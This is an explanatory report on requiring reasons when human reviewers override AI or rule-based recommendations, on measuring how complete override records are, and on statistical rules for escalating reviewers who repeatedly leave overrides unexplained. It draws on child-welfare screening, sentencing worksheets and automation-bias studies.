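# Requiring Reasons When People Override AI Recommendations, and Escalating Repeated Unexplained Overrides

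## What it means to override an AI recommendation

An AI-assisted decision system recommends a decision, and a person called the reviewer has the authority to accept or reject it. Hospitals, banks, courts and welfare offices use such systems. The recommendation may come from a model that learned from past cases, a risk score or a fixed set of rules. A reviewer who decides differently from the recommendation overrides it. Some organisations require reviewers to give a reason for each override, and someone else investigates when the same reviewer repeatedly overrides recommendations without giving reasons.

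Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. A call screener checks each report against official records and decides whether to send an investigator to the family ("screening in") or close the matter ("screening out"). Staff make more than 80 of these decisions a day, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024). Since August 2016 they have used a statistical model, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on the county's records on the people in the report to estimate how likely a judge is to order a child's removal from home within two years. It gives the result as a score from 1 to 20. The software defaults to "screen in" if the score is 18 or more and any child in the household is under 16, and to "screen out" if the score is 12 or less and every child is at least seven. Supervisors may override both defaults and,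 in the department's words, "do so regularly".

An unnecessary investigation intrudes on a family by sending a government caseworker into a home where nothing is wrong, and wrongly closing a report may leave a child in danger. Before the county had the tool, its screeners sent investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and closed one in four of the highest-risk ones, so their unaided judgement was not a safe baseline.

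Staff can override the default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they followed it for 61% of the referrals that the tool marked for automatic screening in and overrode it for the rest, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019).

### The terms

A person accepts a recommendation when their decision follows it and overrides it when their decision departs from it. An override therefore requires a recommendation definite enough to depart from. For many calls in Allegheny, the screener sees only a number, such as 15, with no default attached, so there is nothing to override. The clearest cases are systems that ask for a yes or a no. The UK Home Office uses a tool called IPIC, which applies fixed rules to immigration records and suggests the next action on a case. The Home Office told the UK's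 information regulator, the ICO, that a member of staff either accepts or rejects each suggestion, and that it sets no targets for either.

The override rate is the number of overrides divided by the number of recommendations a reviewer has looked at. A rationale is the recorded reason for a decision. It can be a reason code picked from a fixed menu, free text, or both. A hotline supervisor who screens out a high-scoring call might pick the code "new information from caller" and add in free text that the child now lives with a grandmother in another county.

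Under a loose definition, an override is unexplained only if it has no rationale. A stricter definition also includes overrides whose rationale contains nothing specific to the case, such as "professional judgement" or "disagree with score". For the same set of overrides, an organisation using the loose definition will report fewer as unexplained than one using the stricter definition.

Escalation means sending a single case or a pattern of overrides to another person or body for review. For example, during the first years of the Allegheny tool, a call screener needed a supervisor's approval to screen out a top-scoring call. A pattern might be thirty unexplained overrides by one reviewer in a month.

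### Four possible outcomes

A recommendation is right or wrong, and the reviewer accepts or overrides it, which gives four outcomes. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) measured how often each one occurred in an online experiment. The 240 participants, none of them professional car dealers or appraisers, judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. Each person saw 16 listings with advice from a language model that could also read photographs. Three car experts had determined the right answers beforehand, and the experimenters picked the listings so that the advice was right 75% of the time.

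| | Recommendation right | Recommendation wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts** | Correct decision (54.2% of all decisions) | The system's error goes through (15.3%) |
| **Reviewer overrides** | The reviewer creates an error (20.8%) | The reviewer repairs an error (9.7%) |

Participants overrode the advice in 30.5% of decisions, and about two in three of those overrides turned a right answer into a wrong one. Their final accuracy was 63.9%, but it would have been 75% if they had accepted all the advice.

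These people could tell good advice from bad a little, as they rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice. Harmful overrides outnumbered useful ones mainly because there was three times as much right advice to reject. If people kept rejecting right and wrong advice at those rates, useful overrides would outnumber harmful ones once the system's accuracy fell below about 58%. Whether overrides do good or harm on balance therefore depends on both the system's accuracy and the reviewer's skill, neither of which can be inferred from the override rate alone.

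Physicians were better at telling right advice from wrong in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). Forty-six physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an answer with cited sources from a system built on a language model, and could change their own answer. Over 736 decisions, the advice led them to correct 110 wrong answers and abandon 23 right ones. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the system was wrong, and physicians kept their answer in 31 of these (65%). In 171 cases the physician was wrong at first and the system was right, and physicians did not adopt the correct answer in 61 of these (36%). Mistaken rejections were still about twice as common as sound ones, because there were far more cases in which the system was right and the physician wrong than the reverse. The study used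 examination-style questions, not patients, which probably makes the right answer look more settled than it is in a clinic.

A software fault in Allegheny County made it possible to observe staff repairing a tool's mistakes in real work. In the tool's early period, the fault fed wrong inputs into some of the scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Staff screened in 66% of the cases that carried the "mandatory" flag, but 57% of the cases that carried it by mistake. The difference was larger where the fault had made a score too low. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, staff screened in almost 60% of the understated ones and about 30% of the others. Where investigators visited, the county offered services in more than half of the understated cases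 and 15% of the others.

That last comparison provides some evidence because investigators never see the score, but it is incomplete because nobody visits the families whose calls the screeners close. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that staff caught the errors because they could still hear the call and read the original records, though a study of past decisions cannot establish that. Staff needed a supervisor's approval to reject a mandatory flag, yet they still rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones.

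### Automation bias and distrust of algorithms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's recommendation without enough checking. De-Arteaga and colleagues divide the resulting errors into those of omission, where the person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and those of commission, where the person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with a suggested rating beside each. The experimenters had made up the suggestions but told the radiologists that they came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and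 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These results measure how radiologists respond to what they believe is AI advice, not how any actual product performs.

Other experiments find a much smaller effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) examines pathologists' estimates of how much of a tissue sample is tumour. In 560 assessments made with AI advice, the pathologists moved their estimate across a clinically relevant threshold to agree with the AI only 67 times. They corrected an error in 29 of those cases and abandoned a correct judgement in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments.

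The opposite failing is unwarranted distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People who have seen a system make a mistake tend to ignore it afterwards, even where it is more accurate than they are. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred human judgement despite seeing evidence that the algorithm predicted better. In the car-price experiment, participants rejected 28% of the correct advice, which gives a rough measure of the harm. Some of those rejections surely came from misjudging the car and were unrelated to attitudes to AI.

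*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Both definitions describe what a person did but not why. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating may have considered it carefully and agreed. A log of acceptances and overrides does not show whether an error was careless or considered, which is one reason to ask reviewers to write down their reasoning.

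### Rejecting a recommendation, switching off the system, changing its rules

"Human oversight" of AI can refer to different powers. A reviewer who rejects one recommendation changes the result for one person, but the system treats the next case as before. Switching the system off stops the recommendations for everyone. Changing its rules, by retraining the model, moving a threshold or altering what the model predicts, affects every later case. Allegheny County did this when it dropped one of the tool's two original predictions, the chance of another report about the same child, because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

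Different people usually hold these powers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital where a radiologist corrects the AI-generated report on one patient, a system designer watches for declining accuracy over many patients and retrains the model, and a compliance officer can demand the retraining. The control this report describes applies to the radiologist's power to reject single recommendations.

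It is not always clear what counts as an override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists changing the system's inputs as one way a person can intervene while it is running, along with overwriting its decision or passing the matter to someone else. A reviewer who edits the inputs until the recommendation is the one they want has in effect rejected the original recommendation, but the log may show an acceptance.

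People who are authorized to override a recommendation can't always do so in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much help they got. Client advisers had the authority to override the category, but according to the European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025), they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In a milder case, some Allegheny screeners told interviewers that they were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree with the score. A low override rate may therefore mean that the system is good or that disagreeing with it is too much trouble.

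### Why organisations want a record

The most obvious reason to require an explanation for an override is that someone may have to answer for the decision. A reviewer who accepts a recommendation can at least point to it, but an override removes that justification. When a parent, a patient or an auditor asks what happened, the organisation needs to know the reviewer's reasons, and in some fields the law requires it to know them.

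Organisations also want to find reviewers who are careless or biased. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw a risk score for each defendant. Judges overrode low and moderate scores more often for black defendants than for white ones, which helped widen the racial gap in detention after the scores were introduced. In Allegheny County, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign of a comparable racial difference in how closely staff followed the tool. Counting overrides is enough to find such a difference, but recorded reasons would also let an auditor check whether judges gave the same explanations for similar defendants.

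The third use is to find faults in the system. A software fault showed Allegheny's screeners some incorrect scores. They worked around it case by case, and their decisions matched the correct scores more closely than the displayed ones. Repeated reasons such as "file shows earlier removals, score seems too low" might have led someone to the fault sooner.

The last two uses conflict. Thirty overrides by one reviewer may be evidence about the reviewer or about the system, and whoever receives the escalation has to work out which. People disagree on three questions that determine whether the record can help. The first is whether having to give a reason improves the decision or only makes overrides rarer. The second is whether reviewers record the reasons they acted on, since a reviewer in a hurry can pick the first code on the menu. The third is whether people who override often are usually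 wrong, which seems to be the premise of a rule that sends them for review. Two in three overrides in the car-price experiment were mistakes, but the participants were amateurs using a fairly accurate system, and the result does not show that those who overrode most were the worst at judging car prices.

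## Recording the reason and reporting how complete the record is

Answering any of these questions requires a record of each override. Suppose an office decides applications for emergency housing grants, and a model reads each application and recommends approving or refusing it. The model recommends refusing one woman's application because her income is over the limit.

The software displays the recommendation with the income figure it is based on and saves a copy of both. The reviewer opens the file, finds a letter from the woman's employer confirming that her job ended in March, and chooses "approve". The software detects that this choice differs from the recommendation and opens a box for the reason. The reviewer picks the code "information out of date" from a menu and types "job ended 3 March, employer's letter on file". The software stores the entry with the time and releases the grant.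 Six months later an auditor checks the woman's tax record and adds to the entry that she was eligible.

This reviewer gives the reason seconds after deciding. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that an explanation should record the reasoning as it happened, not summarize it later. Seck is writing about AI systems, but the point also holds for people, because a reviewer who explains Monday's decisions on Friday is partly guessing.

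### The fields

Among the measures in the ICO's *Human review* guidance are a log of overrides with the reasons for them and a note of what the reviewer considered before the final decision. The regulator leaves the choice of fields to each organisation. An auditor would need at least these:

| Field | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|
| Recommendation and system version | Whether the decision departed from the recommendation, and whether overrides rose after an update |
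| What the reviewer saw | Whether the screen showed the facts that the reviewer needed, and showed them correctly |
| Decision, and who took it | How often each reviewer and each team overrides |
| Reason, and who entered it | Whether the reason fits the case file, and whether similar cases get similar reasons |
| Times of display, decision and reason | How long the reviewer spent on the case, and whether the reason came late |
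| Later outcome | Whether the override was right |

What the reviewer saw is the easiest of these to lose. In *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a discussion on a European Commission web forum, Phiri (2026) imagines a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation, and asks whether the hospital could establish six months later what was on the screen, which model version produced the recommendation, and whether the clinician was still able to intervene. Another participant, Royce Priem, replied that some of these facts exist only at the moment of the decision, so the software has to capture them then.

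These are opinions from a forum, but the software fault in Allegheny County supports them. If the county had kept only the correct scores, a screener who followed a wrong score would have appeared to override the tool.

The version number helps the auditor distinguish problems with the system from problems with the staff. Suppose the grants office's override rate goes from 8% in March to 15% in April. If the office installed a new version of the model on 1 April, the auditor should look at the model first.

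The later outcome is the hardest field to fill. The office can check whether people who received grants were eligible, but it learns little about people it refused unless they appeal. It will therefore know more about overrides that turned a refusal into an approval than about those that turned an approval into a refusal. The office also needs to record every accepted recommendation, even without a reason, so that it can calculate an override rate.

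Each extra field takes time to complete, so the software should fill in whatever it can and leave the reviewer only the decision and the reason. Maryland's criminal courts have a sentencing worksheet that grew too long. Judges there use guidelines, a fixed grid with no AI, that give a sentence range, such as six months to three years, based on scores for the offence and the offender's criminal history. A judge may depart from the range but has to document why on the worksheet. It now has more than 80 fields, according to the Maryland State Commission on Criminal Sentencing Policy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), and in November 2025 the commission's staff began looking for fields to remove.

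A record is also of little use to an auditor if someone can rewrite it undetected. In Seck's design, the software gives each entry a code computed from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters an old entry, the codes no longer match, and a check reveals the change. A reviewer correcting a reason has to add a new entry and leave the old one in place. Seck tested the whole design on at most 11 invented or adapted insurance appeals, far too few to establish how it would work in a busy office.

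### Menus and free text

On Maryland's worksheet, the judge can enter up to three codes from a printed list and add other reasons in free text. The codes make reasons easy to count, whereas with free text alone someone would have to read and sort every worksheet. In single-count cases in fiscal year 2025, judges cited a plea agreement in 37.4% of departures below the range, a recommendation from the prosecutor or the probation service in the same share, and the offender's commitment to treatment in 9.8%.

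A menu contains only the reasons that its designers foresaw. In July 2025 the Maryland commission revised its list to better match the reasons judges were submitting and their answers to a survey. It dropped some rare reasons, such as coercion, and added others, including that the offender's criminal history is less serious than the score suggests. A judge who picks that code is reporting that the guidelines measured the case badly, which is what the people who maintain them most need to know. The commission would have found it harder to discover that it needed this code if judges had been able to choose only from the old menu.

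Changing the list of reasons makes the statistics harder to compare over time. The old list had a code for "diminished capability for judgment", which judges cited in 4.4% of downward departures in fiscal 2025. The new list lacks that code but has one for a mental or physical condition that reduces culpability. Anyone comparing 2025 with 2026 needs to know which list the judges used, so the record should include the versions of both the list and the system.

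A free-text reason can be as uninformative as a vague code. "Judicial discretion" is not on Maryland's list, but it appears as a reason in 6.7% of downward departures, and it means only that the judge had the power to depart.

Even a reason that looks specific can leave out the facts of the case. The U.S. Sentencing Commission, which maintains similar guidelines for the federal courts, examined this in a 2003 report. In 120 cases, the judge went below the range because the criminal history score made the defendant's record look worse than it was, but the judge explained how on the form in only 21 of them (17.5%). Judges cited a plea agreement in 178 cases and gave the reason behind the agreement in 30.3% of them. They cited "general mitigating circumstances" in 223 cases and named the circumstances in 51.1%.

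The commission acknowledged that the judges may have explained themselves fully at the hearing, so these figures do not measure how well they reasoned. But the commission relied on the forms alone for its information on departures, and it found that they often gave too little detail to assess whether a departure was appropriate. Maryland's figures probably have the same weakness, because the two reasons its judges cite most often identify who proposed or agreed to a lower sentence but not why.

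For most offices, a code plus a line of text is best. The code "information out of date" lets the grants office count how many bad recommendations came from old income data, and the text lets an auditor check the employer's letter in that file. An office that worries about the extra typing can require text only when the code is vague. Maryland's list comes close to this, since its codes for "other circumstances" carry the instruction "explain".

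### When the reviewer leaves the field blank

The strictest response to a blank reason field is to block the decision until the reviewer fills it in. Every override then has a reason, but a reviewer in a hurry may type anything to get past the box or accept a recommendation they would otherwise have rejected.

In Maryland, the judge or a member of staff completes the worksheet after the judge has passed sentence. The software will not submit a worksheet that shows a departure without a reason, but this does not block the sentence itself. The rule can ensure reasons only on the worksheets that the commission receives, although the commission writes that it ensures reasons are collected for all departures. In fiscal 2025 the commission received worksheets for 93.5% of eligible cases. A court that has no reason to enter can leave the worksheet unfinished, and the overall figure does not show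 how many of the missing 6.5% were departures.

A more lenient office lets the decision go ahead and marks the override as unexplained. This takes none of the reviewer's time, and a blank an auditor can count is more useful than a reason the reviewer made up. The mark can also put some pressure on the reviewer if other people see it, as in a trial on antibiotic prescribing in which the software noted in the patient's record that the doctor had given no justification. If nobody looks at the marks, though, reviewers have little incentive to fill in the field.

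An office can also let the decision go ahead and set a deadline for the reason, such as the end of the shift. Urgent decisions need this arrangement, because a doctor who overrides a drug alert while a patient's heart is failing cannot stop to type, and neither can a hotline supervisor who wants an investigator at a house within the hour. If the software blocked them until they gave a reason, they would have to write a paragraph to reject a recommendation they could accept with one click, when delay does the most harm. Marking the override as permanently unexplained would be unfair to someone who had a good reason and no time to write it down.

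The deadline should be short where the outcome is known quickly. A doctor who writes the reason after learning whether the patient survived will find it hard not to let that knowledge affect the explanation. The office can reduce this effect by asking for a reason code at the time of the override, if that is safe, and a written explanation later. It should count the override as pending until the deadline passes. If the reason comes in after the deadline, the office should keep the times of both the override and the reason, so that the entry still shows as late.

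Federal courts have a much longer deadline. The PROTECT Act of 2003 gave them 30 days from the judgment to send their documents to the U.S. Sentencing Commission, and made each district's chief judge responsible for doing so. It also required the commission to tell Congress every year which districts had failed to comply. Before the act, the commission wrote to the courts once a year with a list of cases that seemed to have documents missing. In fiscal 2001 it had no statement of reasons for 70.7% of cases in the Central District of California, 56.5% in Utah and 42.1% in the Eastern District of Virginia.

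By fiscal 2007, only three districts were missing more than 5% of their documents, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission. Courts also had to use a standard form by then, which may have contributed as much to the improvement as the deadline or the prospect of appearing on a list for Congress.

### Field completeness and substantive completeness

Field completeness measures how many overrides have anything at all in the rationale field:

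**Field completeness = overrides with a rationale that is not blank ÷ all overrides**

Substantive completeness measures how many have a reason that bears on the case:

**Substantive completeness = overrides with a reason specific to the case ÷ all overrides**

Suppose the grants office has 20 reviewers, who each see 500 recommendations in a year. Of those 10,000 recommendations they override 1,000, an override rate of 10%. The records of the 1,000 overrides look like this:

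| What the reviewer recorded | Overrides | Counts as field complete | Counts as substantively complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | No | No |
| Only the code "professional judgement" | 300 | Yes | No |
| A specific code | 400 | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningful text | 150 | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningless text, such as "ok" | 50 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **900** | **550** |

Field completeness is 900 ÷ 1,000, or 90%. Substantive completeness is (400 + 150) ÷ 1,000, or 55%. A manager who reports only the 90% doesn't disclose that 350 of the completed fields explain nothing. The office has 100 unexplained overrides under the loose definition and 450 under the strict one.

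A computer can calculate field completeness, but substantive completeness depends heavily on what someone decides counts as specific. The 55% figure includes all 400 overrides with a specific code. A stricter auditor might also require an explanation of how the code applied to the case. If the records met that standard at the same rate as the federal forms on criminal history (17.5%), only 70 of the 400 would count, and substantive completeness would drop to 22%. At the rate for the forms on mitigating circumstances (51.1%), it would be about 35%. The office should therefore publish its definition with a few examples of entries that pass and fail.

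Someone also has to read the free text, because software that checks only for a minimum number of characters will let meaningless entries through, as has happened in hospital records. Reading 200 entries is a day's work. An office with 20,000 could read a random sample of 400 to estimate the share of meaningful entries to within about five percentage points. Two people should read the same entries separately, without knowing who wrote them, and the office should report how often they disagreed.

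Neither measure reveals whether a reason is true. "Job ended 3 March" counts as specific even if the woman is still employed.

### What a completeness report should contain

A completeness report should give both measures, with the numbers behind each percentage. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Reasons Given by Sentencing Courts for Other Departures Below the Guideline Range* does this for field completeness. Between late June and the end of September 2004, federal judges made 772 downward departures that the prosecution had not sponsored, and the commission had reasons for 765 of them, or 99.1%. For October 2004 to early January 2005, it counted 752 downward departures and could not determine the reason for 41, so 94.5% had a usable reason. The notes to the two tables describe the gap in different words, so the drop may reflect a change in how staff counted. Readers can see this possibility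 because the commission published its counts and wording. Maryland law, in a version on FindLaw, requires the state's sentencing commission to report the number and percentage of departures, and the same for each reason that judges cite.

The share of records missing a reason can vary widely with the denominator. In fiscal 2006, the U.S. Sentencing Commission had a leftover category of 929 sentences below the range, and in 862 of them the form contained too little information to determine a reason. That is 93% of the category but 1.2% of all 72,585 sentences that year. Calculating field completeness for the federal record would require the number of all sentences outside the range, so neither percentage measures it.

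A report also has to separate explained overrides from unexplained ones. In its main table for fiscal 2025, the U.S. Sentencing Commission puts below-range sentences with a cited reason in the same category as those without one, so readers can't work out from the table how many judges gave no reason.

National or office-wide averages can hide large local gaps. The US General Accounting Office found in *Federal Drug Offenses* that the commission received at least 96% of the key documents on drug sentences from fiscal 1999 to 2001, but that the Central District of California did not send its statement of reasons for most of its cases in that period. When that form was missing, the commission did not record a departure, so both the district's departure rate and its data on reasons were unreliable.

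The grants office should therefore break both measures down by team. Its 100 blanks might come from all 20 reviewers, five each, or from just two people. Breaking the measures down by type of case might show that reviewers skip the reason mainly on urgent applications, for which the office may need to set a later deadline. A breakdown by system version might show that the blanks began when an update moved the box to another screen.

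The report should count late entries separately from on-time and missing ones. If the grants office's reviewers entered 200 of their 900 reasons after the deadline, field completeness was 70% at the deadline and reached 90% only after someone reminded the reviewers. Both figures are useful, since an auditor should have less confidence in a reason written weeks after the decision.

The report should list the cases that are exempt. Maryland's commission publishes a table of the cases that need no worksheet, such as hearings on a breach of probation and offences that cannot lead to prison. It also counts a sentence as within the guidelines, whatever its length, if the court has approved a binding plea agreement on it. These agreements accounted for 30.3% of sentencing events in fiscal 2025. The commission's reason for the rule is that such agreements reflect a local consensus on the right sentence,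 but the rule makes the state's departure rate lower than the share of sentences that fall outside the range.

The last item is overrides that reviewers make outside the system, for example by phone or on paper during a power cut, or disguise as acceptances by editing the inputs. Percentages calculated from the log alone omit these, so the office has to compare the log with a list that someone else keeps. The U.S. Sentencing Commission found missing documents partly by matching its cases against a database that the courts' administrative office kept. The grants office could compare its log with its payments. If it found 50 grants that reviewers had approved by phone against the recommendation, without recording a reason, the number of overrides would rise to 1,050. Field completeness would fall from 90% to 86%, and substantive completeness from 55% to 52%.

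## Detecting and escalating repeated unexplained overrides

The grants office's 20 reviewers left the reason blank for 100 of their 1,000 overrides in a year. Everyone forgets sometimes, so the office needs a rule for when to look into one person's blanks. If it sets the threshold carelessly, the rule will flag nearly every reviewer or miss those who rarely give reasons.

### What to count

Blank reason fields are the obvious starting point because software can count them overnight. But that count misses reasons that contain no information about the case. A stricter rule that includes them needs someone to read the entries. It also needs a much higher threshold, because the average number of unexplained overrides per reviewer rises from five to 22 or 23.

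The rule should be based on the share of a reviewer's overrides that are unexplained. A rule that flags anyone with ten unexplained overrides would catch a reviewer with 12 out of 200 (6%) but miss one with 8 out of 20 (40%), even though the first reviewer is more conscientious.

The period has to be long enough to collect some evidence. These reviewers each make about four overrides a month, and a manager can learn almost nothing from two blank reasons out of four. A year provides much better evidence, but a reviewer's carelessness may go unchecked for that long. An office can instead count each person's last 50 overrides, however long they took. This applies the same test to everyone, though people who seldom override take longer to reach 50.

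Someone also has to choose how to group overrides for counting. Counts by reviewer find individual habits, while the completeness report's breakdowns by team, case type and system version can point to a cause that several reviewers share. But each extra breakdown increases the chance of a false alarm. If the office checks 20 reviewers on five case types, it runs 100 tests, and if each test has a 1% false alarm rate, each round will produce one false alarm on average.

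The office also needs a baseline for comparing reviewers. The office average is easy to calculate, but if everybody leaves half their reasons blank, nobody stands out. A few reviewers can also distort the average. If two reviewers were responsible for all 100 blanks, it would still be 10% even though the other 18 always gave a reason. The median, which would be zero, is a better guide to what is normal there. A fixed standard, such as 5%, avoids both problems, but someone has to justify the number. The office could reasonably use the median to find unusual individuals and a fixed standard to judge the office as a whole.

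### How often chance alone triggers a flag

Suppose that all 20 reviewers are equally careful. Each makes 50 overrides and has a 10% chance of leaving any one of them blank. They will average five blanks, but by luck some will have two and others nine. The binomial formula gives the probability that a reviewer has exactly *k* blanks:

**P(k blanks) = C(50, k) × 0.1^k × 0.9^(50 − k)**

Here C(50, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* of the 50 overrides are the blank ones.

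A rule that flags anyone with three or more blanks would flag about 18 of the 20 reviewers, although they are identical. Each reviewer has a probability of 0.005 of leaving no blanks, 0.029 of leaving one and 0.078 of leaving two. These total about 0.11, so the probability of three or more is 0.89.

If the office raises the threshold to eleven, the probability of wrongly flagging a given reviewer falls to 0.009. The probability of wrongly flagging at least one of the 20 is 1 − (1 − 0.009)^20, or about 0.17, so this would happen roughly one year in six. The office would still have a 0.92 probability of flagging a reviewer who leaves 30% of reasons blank.

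With only 10 overrides per reviewer, detection is much less reliable. Flagging anyone who leaves four or more reasons blank has a false-alarm probability of 0.013, close to that of the previous rule, but it catches a reviewer who leaves 30% of reasons blank with a probability of only 0.35. Lowering the threshold to three would catch more of these reviewers but would also flag more careful ones.

Checking more often also produces more false alarms. Suppose the office runs the test every quarter, when each reviewer has made about 12 overrides, and flags anyone who left four or more reasons blank. A reviewer who leaves 30% blank has a 0.51 probability of being flagged in any one quarter, and a 0.94 probability of being flagged at least once during the year. The office would also get about two false alarms a year, roughly ten times as many as under the annual rule of eleven. Finding the problem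 months sooner may justify the extra false alarms, provided that the first response to a flag is mild.

All these figures assume that one blank doesn't make another more likely, but blanks can come in clusters. If a software fault wipes the reason box for eight of a reviewer's overrides in one afternoon, and the reviewer leaves the box blank for the usual 10% of the other 42, there will be about twelve blanks in total. Whoever receives the flag should check the dates of the blanks before saying anything to the reviewer.

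### Allowing for small caseloads and different cases

Reviewers rarely make the same number of overrides, so a single threshold won't suit all of them. A funnel plot accounts for this by showing each reviewer as a dot, with the number of overrides on the horizontal axis and the share with the reason left blank on the vertical axis. A horizontal line marks the baseline, here 10%. Curved control limits above and below it show how far a typical reviewer's share might vary by chance. The limits are far apart on the left, where reviewers have made few overrides, and get closer to the baseline on the right.

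A common approximation puts them three standard deviations from the baseline:

**Control limits = p ± 3 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)**

In this formula *p* is the baseline and *n* the number of overrides. With a 10% baseline the upper limit is 38.5% for 10 overrides, 22.7% for 50 and 16.4% for 200. The approximation is poor for small numbers (for 50 overrides, the lower limit is below zero), so the office would do better to calculate its thresholds from the binomial formula directly. These thresholds all have a false-alarm probability of about 1%:

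| Overrides | Blanks that trigger a flag | Share blank | Probability of flagging a 10% reviewer | Probability of flagging a 30% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40% | 0.013 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 6 | 30% | 0.011 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 11 | 22% | 0.009 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 18 | 18% | 0.010 | 0.998 |

The last column shows why the test needs a minimum number of overrides. Below about 20, it misses the careless reviewer about half the time or more, so a clean result from ten overrides is little evidence of care. The office should carry the count forward until there are enough cases.

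Reviewers also handle different mixes of cases. Suppose that 200 of the office's 1,000 overrides were on urgent applications, and that reviewers left the reason blank on 30% of those and 5% of the ordinary ones. The total is still 100 blanks, 60 urgent and 40 ordinary. At those rates, a reviewer on the emergency desk with 40 urgent overrides and 10 ordinary ones would leave 12.5 blanks on average. The rule of eleven would flag this reviewer about three times in four, even though they leave blanks at the same rates as everyone else on each type of application.

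A threshold of eleven blanks would also miss a colleague who left ten blanks in 50 ordinary overrides. The expected number is 2.5, and ten or more would be very unlikely by chance (about 2 in 10,000). Adjusting for case mix means calculating each reviewer's expected number of blanks from the types of case they handled, then comparing it with their actual number.

The adjustment can go too far, because it treats a 30% blank rate on urgent cases as normal when the emergency desk may have a bad habit of leaving the reason blank. The office should adjust only for things outside the reviewer's control, and look separately at why urgent cases have so many blanks.

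### What happens after a flag

A flag says only that a number is unusual, so the first response should be something that does little harm if the reviewer has done nothing wrong. The grants office might use these steps:

| Response | When the office uses it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder | 8 or more blanks in 50 overrides | Nobody; the software sends it |
| Review of a sample of cases | 11 or more blanks | A quality officer outside the team |
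| Conversation | The sample reveals no fault or other innocent cause | The reviewer's manager |
| Second signature on each override | 11 or more blanks in the next 50 overrides | A small panel |
| Limits on authority to override | The second signatory often finds the overrides unsound | The same panel, with a right of appeal |

A typical reviewer has a 0.12 probability of reaching eight blanks, so two or three of the 20 would get an undeserved reminder each year, which takes them a minute. A second signature is more intrusive, so the office should have much stronger evidence before requiring one. A typical reviewer has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of reaching eleven blanks in each of two successive sets of 50 overrides, while the 30% reviewer has a 0.85 chance. The panel should still check for a persistent cause, such as a posting to the emergency desk.

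Reviewing a sample of the unexplained overrides can show whether the decisions were sound, which can't be judged from the missing reasons alone. With eleven such overrides, the quality officer can read every file. If the reviewer was right each time, the office has a record-keeping problem and may need only to explain why the reasons matter.

The conversation may show that the reviewer has too much work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which deals with people who approve the actions of AI agents, recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. Managers would watch queue length, time per item, the override rate and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load is too high, the organisation slows the system down, pauses low-priority work or adds reviewers. The same remedy suits a grants office where reviewers leave more reasons blank as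 the caseload rises, because reminders don't give them more time.

For the final step, the office can adapt the limits that banks place on credit experts who review a statistical model's grades for borrowers. *Bounds for rating override rates* (Tasche, 2012) lists some typical ones. A bank may allow experts only to lower a grade, forbid changes to the best grades, or allow a change only if it moves the borrower by several grades. These limits apply to all the bank's experts, but the office could impose a similar one on a single reviewer, for example by letting them turn refusals into approvals but not the reverse.

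Neither the reviewer's manager alone nor the system's owner should decide whether to require a second signature or impose a limit. A manager may have their own reasons for wanting few overrides, as some did in Poland's employment offices, and the owner may tend to see each override as a mistake.

The original decision should normally stand while the office looks into an unexplained override. A missing reason doesn't prove that the decision was wrong, and an applicant should not lose a grant because a reviewer left it out. The office should suspend a decision only if a second reader finds a serious error or if waiting would make the harm irreversible. It also needs a way to reopen old cases. The ICO expects organisations to have a process for reviewing decisions again or overturning them, and gives "one rogue human reviewer" as an example. The office should tell any applicant whose approval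 is at risk and give them a chance to respond.

The reviewer should see the list of overrides, the baseline and the calculation, and have time to reply. They may point to a software fault or an unusual run of cases, or supply the missing reasons, which the log should mark as late. If they dispute the quality officer's reading of the files, someone else should read the files without knowing what the officer concluded. When the reviewer's answer is convincing, the office should close the flag and record why, so that the next manager doesn't hold it against the reviewer.

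### When many reviewers override the same kind of case

A rule that tracks overrides by individual reviewers will miss a fault in the model that affects all of them. Suppose the grants model uses income from last year's tax return and keeps recommending refusal for self-employed people whose businesses have since failed. It makes 200 such recommendations in a year, and reviewers override 120 of them. At the office's usual 10% override rate, they would have overridden about 20. But the 120 overrides come to only six per reviewer, and none will count as unexplained if the reviewers give reasons for them all.

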